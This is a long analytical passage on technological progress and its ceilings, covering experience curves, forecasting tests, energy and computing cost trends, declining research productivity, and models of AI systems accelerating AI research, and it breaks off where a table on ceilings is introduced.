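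The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The two rules give the same forecast if cumulative output grows exponentially. For example, if cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 11 percent a year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case it examined, so past data can hardly show which rule is right. The choice would matter a great deal if AI allowed factories to expand much faster than before, because costs would then fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate under the generalised Moore's law. The correlation between output and cost doesn't establish that higher output lowers cost, because a cheaper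 product also sells more.

A coming plateau is even harder to detect in young technologies. According to *The structure of technological learning* (2026), nobody can yet reliably estimate the learning rate of machines that make hydrogen from water, and their different parts may become cheaper for different reasons.

### How well simple rules have forecast

Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, fitting each rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.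 A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

The errors grew with time, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for each further year. For example, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

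Farmer and Lafond's test bears more directly on plateaus. For 53 technologies, they assumed that the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years would continue, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They treat cost as a random walk with drift, so each year's surprise shifts the whole future path. With m years of past data, the squared error τ years ahead is then proportional to τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from accumulated surprises, and the τ²/m term comes from possible error in estimating the trend.

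If technologies commonly reached a ceiling within 20 years, these forecasts would be too optimistic on the whole. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few records are long enough for that comparison. By contrast, in a test on six energy technologies described in the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), both experts and statistical models tended to underestimate cost reductions.

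Smooth curves also miss the pauses that are common in performance records. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), a 2005 study by Sood and Tellis of 14 technologies in four markets found steps separated by periods of little improvement instead of a single S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a model called Step And Wait and tested it on 25 technologies. The model forecast better than two standard S-curve models. Moore's law and Kryder's law, its equivalent for hard disks, both failed for at least one technology in every market. The steps that followed long pauses were large.

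M'Hamdi and Jeong studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked a benchmark that only the best 1 percent of products reached. They counted an advance when the benchmark improved by more than about 26 percent between observations. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 lasted a single year. The threshold partly explains this, since a steady improvement of 20 percent a year would never count as an advance. But when they varied the threshold from 12 to 100 percent, single-year episodes still made up 72 to 83 percent of all episodes.

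They then tried to predict advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities. An advance occurred in only 11 percent of the cases they tested, so several flat years in a row are normal. Adding 20 indicators of competition and product variety to a capability's own history made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. When the larger model gave a 30 to 40 percent chance of an advance, one occurred only 10 percent of the time. Prices and sales might be better predictors, but the catalogues did not record them.

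### Solar panels and wind turbines

In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar panel capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. If the price had then kept falling at the rate Farmer and Lafond used, it would have been about $0.30 in 2023, and their error formula gives a likely range of roughly $0.15 to $0.62. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The price was therefore slightly better than forecast, and it fell about 8,000-fold between 1956 and 2023.

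Efficiency explains little of this. The first practical silicon cells, in the 1950s, converted about 6 percent of sunlight into electricity, and commercial panels now convert about 24 percent, a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from cheaper materials and manufacturing.

Panels now make up less than half the cost of building a solar plant. In 2023 they cost about $260 per kilowatt, while mounting, wiring, installation and permits cost $300 to $900. Even free panels would reduce the cost of a plant by only 22 to 46 percent. But the non-panel costs have fallen about as fast as panel costs. If both trends continue, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

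Limited demand could slow the decline in cost. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so installation has to slow before then. If cost depends on cumulative output, as in Wright's law, Baumgärtner and Farmer's estimate for 2050 rises to between $12 and $15.

Wind power is more likely to reach a plateau. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, but the average cost of everything else in a wind farm has not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind electricity will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. If the part of the cost above $35 shrinks by 4 percent a year, wind electricity costs roughly $56 today and would fall by only a factor of 1.6 before leveling off.

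That floor consists mostly of installation and other project costs, which have nothing to do with the physics of turbines. It would fall if someone found a cheaper way to build wind farms. It was also hard to see in advance, because when turbines made up most of the cost, a steady fall in their price looked like a steady fall in the cost of wind power, just as the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

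### Batteries, DNA sequencing and hard disks

Lithium-ion battery prices have so far followed a path more like that of solar panels than that of wind farms. The average price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to a little over $100 in 2025. It rose in 2022, when lithium was scarce, which suggests that the cost of raw materials may eventually limit how far prices can fall. But manufacturers can change the materials, and many have already switched from nickel and cobalt to iron.

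The price of DNA sequencing has fallen at one of the fastest rates on record, averaging 57 percent a year in the 13 years of data that Farmer and Lafond used, but the fall was very uneven. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $10 million in 2007. New machines that read millions of fragments at once then cut the cost to about $10,000 by 2011. From 2012 to early 2015 it stayed at roughly $4,000 to $6,000, and an S-curve fitted in 2014 would have shown a convincing plateau. Later in 2015 the cost dropped below $1,500, and by 2022 it was about $500. The machines behind the 2015 drop used much the same chemistry as their predecessors, so a physical limit cannot have caused the pause.

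The price of hard disk storage fell by an average of 44 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, but since about 2010 it has fallen by closer to 15 percent a year. Physics is part of the reason. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and thermal motion can flip grains that are too small. The same reliability problem keeps transistors' energy use well above the Landauer limit. More strongly magnetic materials hold their state better, but the drive has to heat each spot with a laser to write to it, and manufacturers took many years to make that work in a product. Demand also changed, as flash memory replaced disks in most laptops and left data centres as the main customers.

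Airliner speed, one of Gordon's examples, is a clearer case of a plateau caused by demand. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it attracted too few customers to end the plateau. According to *Technology Evolution* (2001), most research on technological change looks at what engineers can supply and neglects what customers want.

### What the databases leave out

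The tests may make progress look more reliable than it is, because technologies that fail early leave no long price record. Nagy and colleagues used every dataset they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded any product that companies abandoned sooner.

Farmer and Lafond filtered their data further by dropping the 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. Even among technologies with cost records, then, about a fifth were not clearly improving. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it means that the finding of little bias applies to technologies that improved over their whole record, and nobody knew at the start of a record whether that technology would be one of them.

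The sample also consists mostly of chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of its 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, and those series end during the long post-war boom, so they omit any later plateau. Only five technologies became cheaper by more than about 12 percent a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes. Moore's law is therefore a poor guide to how fast an ordinary technology improves.

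Selection does not fully explain the forecasts' success, however. Within the sample, forecasts made without knowledge of later years performed well over ten-year horizons, and solar prices kept falling after the study ended. The tests support extrapolating an established trend for about ten years, but they provide much less evidence about the chances of a new technology that does not yet have one.

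### When a successor takes over

Some plateaus appear in data on a single technology but not in data on the task it performs. Farmer and Lafond found that the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over the last 150 years, with no long-term trend. Solar power has since given electricity a source that keeps getting cheaper, but someone who tracked only coal would conclude that the cost of energy for electricity had stopped improving before 1900.

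*The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends in computing as the sum of many S-curves, each from a different innovation. On this view, a flattening curve for one device is not evidence that the whole trend will flatten. Sood and colleagues add that a successor may win on a measure nobody was tracking. For example, makers of cathode-ray monitors competed on picture sharpness, and then flat screens offered compactness.

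Defining a technology more broadly can also make a claim about its progress impossible to refute. If every new product counts as a continuation of the old trend, and the products are chosen afterwards, the trend can never end. A fair test requires naming the task and its unit in advance, such as the cost of storing a gigabyte for a year, and including cases where no successor appeared, such as airliners. A successor also can't escape a limit on the task itself, such as the limit that the human eye sets for lamps.

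Successors can also take a long time to arrive. In 1980 wind power was more than ten times cheaper than solar, and solar took about four decades to overtake it.

### The view that good designs converge

The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that breakthroughs and successor technologies become rarer as an industry matures, because engineers try many designs, keep the best and move on to other problems. The author expects chip progress to end in perhaps 30 years, after which the real cost of useful computing would stay roughly constant. Optical, analogue and superconducting computers have all failed to displace ordinary chips despite the enormous reward for doing so, and the industry has twice considered and rejected X-rays for printing circuits. *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes a similar pattern, in which firms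 experiment freely in a new market and settle into fixed ways of working as it stabilises.

The failure of silicon's rivals so far is weaker evidence than it looks. For 60 years, any alternative to silicon has had to beat chips that kept improving. If those chips stopped improving, a rival that now has to become ten times better within ten years would have a fixed target and more time to reach it. The post also expresses less certainty than usual and says that more than 25 years of chip innovation probably remain.

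Convergence in one product would not stop progress elsewhere. The post gives the example of farming, where innovation moved from planting to breeding, then to fertiliser and automated harvesting. Chips could also keep getting cheaper for some time after their performance levelled off. According to the post, any country can make chips roughly as good as those that were advanced ten years earlier, so competitors would catch up with the leaders and profit margins would fall. Owners could also use the same hardware for decades instead of replacing it every few years.

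Sood and colleagues' data are evidence against the post's view, since the newer technologies in their sample improved faster than the older ones. But one reason they offer is that more researchers, with more money and better tools, now work on new technologies, so research productivity may still have fallen.

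## Whether research effort is buying less progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which Vinding cites, found that research productivity has fallen across a range of industries, products and companies. In the best-known case, computer chips, the pace of progress did not slow, but the research effort needed to maintain it grew enormously.

### Measuring research productivity

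Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage rate at which something improves by the effective number of researchers working on it. To get the effective number, they divide all spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker, so equipment and materials count as well as people. The economist Matt Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. If an industry spent $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000, it had 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

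Progress in chips is measured by Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. That is growth of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously (41 percent year over year). The pace held from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold. If research effort in 1971 is set to 1, each unit of effort produced growth of 35 percent a year in 1971 and 1.9 percent (35/18) in 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7 percent a year. To keep transistor counts doubling every two years, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years.

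The table compares this case with the study's others. The figures for crops and for effort in the whole economy come from a later essay in Asterisk. The rates of decline for companies and for the economy come from *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), which disputes the study's conclusion.

| Case | Measure of progress | Progress per year | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity per year |
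|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 35%, steady | 18-fold | 7% |
| US crops, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 1.5%, steady | 6- to 24-fold | 4–8% |
| US companies | Sales and similar figures | Varies | Varies | 8–10% |
| US economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | Slowing | 20-fold | 5% |

Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour, machines and other inputs. The rate for crops is the growth in research effort spread over 40 years.

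In medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life were saved by progress against each disease, and divided this by the number of clinical trials or journal articles about the disease. Over the long run, the number of years saved per trial or article fell. But Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from his newsletter What's New Under the Sun, that medical research productivity held steady or even rose in some periods, mostly before 1990. Cotton and wheat yields also kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research effort.

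Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. Boeing and Hünermund repeated the company analysis in 2020 and found a similar decline in Germany and a much steeper one in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found falling research productivity in manufacturing in all five countries they studied, but mixed results in information services. In a 2020 master's thesis on machine learning, Besiroglu, later a co-author of the CMOS estimate, found that the number of people publishing on computer vision had grown about tenfold, but progress on 56 measures of performance had not sped up.

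### An equation for ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them discover the same things. The exponent β describes how past progress affects the next step, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

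(dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is now the percentage growth rate. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever, as in the growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990. If β is positive, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage each year as A rises. To hold growth at a steady rate g_A, research effort has to grow at a rate g_L that satisfies

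λ × g_L = β × g_A.

With λ at 1, β for chips is 6.7/35, or about 0.19, so each doubling of the transistor count raised the effort needed to keep up the pace by 14 percent. For the whole economy, effort rose 20-fold over about 75 years, or 4 percent a year. If productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year on average, β is about 3, and each doubling of productivity multiplied the effort needed by eight. A lower λ would reduce both values of β in proportion, because the data determine only the ratio of β to λ.

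A positive β does not imply a ceiling. If the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, then with β at 0.19, growth would have slowed from 35 percent a year to 9 percent by 2014. The transistor count would still have risen more than a thousandfold by then, compared with about three million-fold in reality, and it would have kept rising without limit, though by an ever smaller percentage. To represent a ceiling, the equation would need another factor, like the one in the logistic curve, that falls to zero as A approaches its maximum, however many researchers there are.

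Effort per step would rise in either case, so the study's results can't tell us whether a ceiling is near.

### Percentages and absolute amounts

Critics object that the result depends on measuring progress as a percentage. Clancy illustrates the dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. The growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent, so by Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity fell. Yet a year of research added as many bushels per acre as before. This corresponds to a β of exactly 1 in the equation. The example is simplified, since research specifically on corn grew considerably.

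One reply is that scientists today have faster computers, better instruments and more knowledge than scientists did in 1970. According to What's New Under the Sun, under the usual assumptions of growth models, these improvements should let the same number of scientists make larger absolute gains each year, just large enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. The evidence contradicts that prediction. Clancy's simpler reply is that people are used to steady percentage growth and want it to continue, but sustaining it now takes more research.

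The blog Nintil accepts the numbers but questions the expectation they are compared with. Research effort and progress have each followed much the same trend since the 1930s, so perhaps steady progress has always needed exponentially growing inputs and the models that assumed otherwise were wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, thinks this should have been the default expectation. On that view, nothing has gone wrong with research, but keeping up the pace will still take more effort.

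The choice of measure matters much more in some cases than in others. In absolute terms, each effective researcher added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971, so critics can reasonably say that chip research became far more productive. Crop research became less productive even in absolute terms. Yields grew by a factor of about 1.8 between 1969 and 2009 while research effort grew at least sixfold, so each researcher added less than a third as many bushels. In the economy as a whole, productivity rose by a factor of roughly 2.7 while research effort rose 20-fold, so each researcher added about a seventh as much, or less if we allow for slowing growth.

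### Whether the measures fit the research

Researchers also work on goals that the study does not count. Kressel, for example, argues that chip research has improved much besides density, including energy efficiency. A pest-resistant crop can save farmers money on pesticide without raising its yield. Clancy agrees that counting such goals would make research look more productive, but doubts that it would change the conclusion. For research on chip density to have stayed as productive as it was in 1970, its share of the industry's research would have had to fall from 100 percent that year to about 5 percent in 2015. For corn, the share of research aimed at raising yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent.

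The choice of companies also affects the chip figures. Intel's spending dominates the industry's research budget, and Nintil asked whether Intel had simply become less efficient. From 2016 to 2020, AMD's desktop processors became six times as fast on one test while its research budget stayed flat. Intel's processors became 1.5 times as fast on a much larger budget. However, AMD started far behind and relied on TSMC to manufacture its chips.

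Nintil then counted only TSMC and suppliers of chipmaking equipment, to separate manufacturing from design. Their research spending grew about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil gives 8.3-fold after adjusting for consumer prices, but the 55.5 percent inflation it reports would make the increase about tenfold. By any of these figures, research effort grew much faster than the pace of improvement, even with Intel excluded.

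Guzey and Rischel argued in 2021 that most technological progress comes from entirely new technologies, such as the car in place of a faster horse. Even if every technology gets harder to improve, progress can continue with the same research effort if researchers keep moving to new ones. Clancy replies that some of the broader measures should include such moves. Medicine went from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, and companies can switch to whatever is most profitable, but research productivity fell in both cases. The broadest measure, total factor productivity, is imperfect because it can slow for reasons unrelated to technology, such as people spending more of their income on services.

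### Patents and growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) makes a deeper criticism of Bloom and colleagues, who infer from data on research effort and growth that ideas have become scarcer. Growth also depends on what happens to ideas after someone has them. A new seed, for example, does not raise yields if farmers don't plant it. Fort and colleagues therefore use patents to measure ideas, and study separately how research effort leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth.

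One paper linked US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. Over that period, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. Asterisk, drawing on a 2025 version of the paper, reports that the increase was about 50 percent and that "breakthrough" patents per dollar tripled. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. In data on publicly traded companies alone, patents per dollar fell, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. Those companies now account for a smaller share of patents.

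Fort and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of patenting to research spending, which is the percentage change in a firm's patents for each 1 percent change in its spending. It rose from 0.26 to 0.48 between 1977 and 2016. At those values, a firm that doubled its research spending would get about 20 percent more patents at the start of the period and 39 percent more at the end. The estimates do not prove that the spending caused the extra patents, but another influence could explain the trend only if it had grown stronger over the four decades.

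The second link, from patents to growth, is less straightforward than the paper's title suggests. Patents have risen and growth has not, so the economy now gets less growth per patent. But firms whose patents grow faster also have faster growth in sales per worker, and that relationship has not weakened. The growth that patents do not explain has declined, especially since 2002. Asterisk attributes the problem to markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share and that lagging firms no longer catch up with leaders. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may instead be benefiting less from each other's ideas. If so, the problem may lie partly with the ideas, because in Romer's model ideas drive growth largely by being useful to everyone.

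The rise in patents per dollar also conflicts with Bloom and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because it measures new ideas in absolute terms rather than as a percentage of the existing stock. With λ at 1, the equation makes new ideas per researcher proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is less than 1. If patents per dollar rose by half while the total stock of useful patents more than doubled, each dollar still added a smaller percentage to the stock. The finding is good evidence that researchers are not running out of inventions, but much weaker evidence that a constant research effort could sustain percentage growth.

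Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Companies keep many inventions secret, and the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, according to Asterisk. For chips, a failure of markets cannot be the main explanation, because transistor counts measure the chip itself rather than its sales. A market problem of the last few decades also cannot explain a fall in economy-wide research productivity that goes back to the 1930s. It may still explain a good part of the growth slowdown in the recent period that Fort and colleagues cover.

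### Rising returns to R&D

Ando and colleagues tested directly whether research makes factories more productive, rather than relying on patents. They combined the government's R&D surveys with Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, more than 670,000 yearly records of individual plants. For each plant, they estimated how much output it got from its labour, equipment and materials. They then compared plants in the same narrowly defined industry to see how this productivity related to the parent company's research spending a year earlier.

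| Period | Elasticity of productivity to R&D |
|---|---|
| 1977–1991 | 0.010 |
| 1992–1999 | 0.010 |
| 2000–2007 | 0.013 |
| 2008–2018 | 0.019 |

On these figures, doubling a company's research was associated with 0.7 percent higher productivity in the first period and 1.3 percent in the last. This may be because successful companies can afford more research, so Ando and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the changes in R&D predicted from tax credits, and found similar results.

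They then calculated the marginal return, which is the extra revenue from another dollar of accumulated research. The result depends on how fast research becomes obsolete. If research loses 15 percent of its value each year, the return rose from 8.8 percent in the first period to 23.5 percent in the last. If it loses 30 percent a year, the return rose from 16.0 to 48.3 percent.

Companies should keep adding research until the return falls to its cost, so a return this high needs explaining. In Ando and colleagues' model, the annual cost of a dollar of research capital is the interest rate plus the rate of obsolescence. Interest rates fell and tax treatment became more generous, which should have lowered the return. They also found no sign that adjustment costs or employers' bargaining power could explain the rise. They conclude by elimination that research must become obsolete faster than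 it used to, because rivals' research has improved too. A separate estimate supports this, showing that companies cut their own R&D when rivals in the same industry spend more.

This would reconcile rising returns with slow growth. Ando and colleagues explain in a version of their abstract that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of research capital and shortens the life of each innovation. A company can also profit by taking customers from a rival, which adds much less to the economy than to the company's revenue. Private returns can therefore be high even if society gains less from each dollar.

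Ando and colleagues also ask why companies would keep increasing their research if its productivity were really falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. A likely reason is that the industry sold many more chips in 2014 than in 1971. A 35 percent improvement was therefore worth far more, so paying 18 times as many researchers could still make sense.

Clancy's OECD review predates both papers but covers a wide range of other evidence. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of science Nobel Prizes went to work published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. The variety of phrases in scientific paper titles has declined since 2005. None of these measures counts ideas directly, and the Nobel trend may only mean that scientists take longer to recognise important work. Clancy concludes that, with few exceptions, steady percentage progress has needed growing effort, but that this does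 not prove ideas are becoming inherently harder to find. An ageing scientific workforce or poor incentives could have the same effect.

### What a large supply of AI researchers could do

If ideas get harder to find, AI could offset this for a time by adding researchers. Suppose AI raised research effort a thousandfold and effort then stayed constant. With the economy-wide ratio of β to λ at about 3, growth would fall back to its old rate once productivity had risen by a factor of 1,000^(1/3), or ten. For a given ratio, λ affects how quickly this happens but not the size of the gain. A tenfold gain is several times the improvement since the 1930s. Keeping up even the old growth rate after that would take still more researchers, which progress itself could supply if AI systems improve AI.

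The same calculation for chips gives a more than million-billion-fold gain, which is physically impossible. A physical or paradigm limit would therefore stop progress in chips long before the rising difficulty of research did, though rising difficulty could matter much sooner for the whole economy. The equation also leaves out the time needed to run experiments and build factories, so it does not show that a tenfold gain could happen within a decade.

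How much AI could help also depends on why ideas get harder to find. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulated, inventors were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams, presumably because they had more to learn. AI systems might largely avoid this problem, since developers can copy a trained system instead of educating each new researcher. If ideas are instead harder to find because the remaining discoveries need larger instruments or longer trials, copying AI systems would help much less.

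If the main obstacle is turning ideas into output, AI researchers would still be useful, since firms with more patents still grow faster. But AI researchers alone would not persuade farmers to plant a new seed, or help a better company win customers from a protected incumbent. If research now mostly makes rivals' products obsolete, companies that all use AI researchers would cancel out some of each other's gains. Buyers would still get the better products, so society would lose less than the companies would.

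## How ceilings would affect AI systems that improve AI

AI progress could keep accelerating if AI systems helped build their successors, because each generation would add more and better researchers. Forethought describes three such feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots make more of them. Each loop has its own limits, so one can stop while the others continue.

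### Headroom in each loop

Forethought measures all three loops by their effect on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

effective compute = energy used by AI chips × FLOP per joule × software efficiency

Making more chips raises the first term, better chips raise the second, and better software raises the third. Because the terms are multiplied together, the total room for improvement, in orders of magnitude, is the sum of the room left in each.

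Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within CMOS, based on the 200-fold limit of Ho and colleagues, and by about six near the Landauer limit. It also estimates that chip production on Earth could grow by about five orders of magnitude. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote in March 2025, and that share might grow a hundredfold. Solar power might then multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000.

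The factor of 3,000 is very generous. People use energy at an average rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and 3,000 times that is roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels with today's 24 percent efficiency would supply less than half of that power even if they covered the whole planet.

The three estimates add up to 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 if solar panels in space could capture the sun's entire output. If chips never get past the CMOS limit, the total on Earth is still 12 + 2 + 5, or 19. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that effective compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two language models that OpenAI released about four years apart. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law. Nineteen orders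 would be nearly three such jumps, though companies could also use some of the gain to run more copies of a system instead of training a better one.

### Testing the software estimate

Software accounts for more than half of the total and has the weakest evidence. Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude adds the gain from matching human learning efficiency to the gain from surpassing it.

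The first part compares the computation needed to train an AI system with the computation a human brain does while growing up. Forethought puts the human figure at 10^24 FLOP, or about 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Forethought assumed that a similar jump would take GPT-6 to 10^29 FLOP. If that model were as capable as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so software could become that much more efficient before it matched human learning.

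As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a real model was about 5 × 10^26, far below 10^29. That is 500 times the human figure, so using it instead of 10^29 reduces this part of the gap from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the name doesn't indicate how much computation went into it.

The smaller gap also depends on the assumption that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP already matches a person. If matching a person with the same software would take a hundred times as much training compute, the gap is 4.7 orders of magnitude, close to Forethought's original figure. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would also shift the gap by one order of magnitude.

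The second part adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for doing better than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and by the standards of AI training, a brain would learn best from about 10,000 times as much data as anyone encounters in a lifetime. Evolution also had to build brains out of living cells. These are good reasons to think the brain is not the limit, but they don't show how far away the limit is. Forethought's total range is 9 to 15 orders, and it uses the midpoint, 12. If the first part is 2.7 orders, the range becomes 6.7 to 12.7 and the midpoint 9.7. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is "less confident in its methods and conclusions" than usual.

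The table adds a low case, which uses the bottom of the revised software range and assumes that AI takes a larger share of today's electricity but the supply doesn't grow.

| Loop | Forethought's estimate | Chips held to the CMOS limit | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 6.7 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total orders of magnitude | 23 | 19 | 11 |

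Even the low case leaves one and a half times the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### How fast software is improving

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year, so developers need a third as much computation each year to reach the same performance. They also cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent and higher estimate, that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows 6.3-fold a year. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

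| Measure | Gain per year | Years to gain 9.7 orders | Years to gain 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, lower estimate | 3-fold | 20 | 25 |
| Training efficiency, higher estimate | 6.3-fold | 12 | 15 |
| Lower estimate plus gains made after training | 9-fold | 10 | 13 |

The cost of running a model has fallen faster still. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the price of processing a million tokens (pieces of words) fell from $20 in late 2022 to $0.04 less than three years later, and the later model also scored higher. Cheaper hardware explains part of these falls, but the computation a dollar buys on new chips grows only about 1.35-fold a year.

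Some of the measured software progress may also depend on growth in hardware. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computation and small ones when they train with little. If the supply of computation stopped growing, software might improve more slowly.

### When progress speeds itself up

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) what happens when AI systems supply the research effort in the equation for ideas. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is C × A. The equation becomes

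dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β) if computing power stays constant. When λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. When λ is smaller, each improvement adds fewer researchers than the rising difficulty demands, and growth fades.

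Chan and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These estimates suggest acceleration, but the 90 percent interval extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and as low as 0.38 in one of them.

The estimates could also be biased. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on hardware. They measure the efficiency of training, while the equation uses the efficiency of running AI researchers. On the other hand, most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including those would raise r.

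Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord and most economists assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

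### Adding a ceiling

Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that r must eventually drop below 1, because AI progress will meet computational and physical limits. They say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Ord lists several limits that could stop progress well short of the greatest possible intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks may reach the best their design allows, training data may lack the information needed for some skills, or the AI system that starts the process may have flaws it cannot overcome.

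Including the ceiling factor from the logistic curve gives

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β) × (1 − A/A_max)

The table applies this to Chan and colleagues' values, comparing growth without a ceiling to growth with a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting efficiency. That ceiling allows three orders of magnitude of improvement, less than half the low estimate for software.

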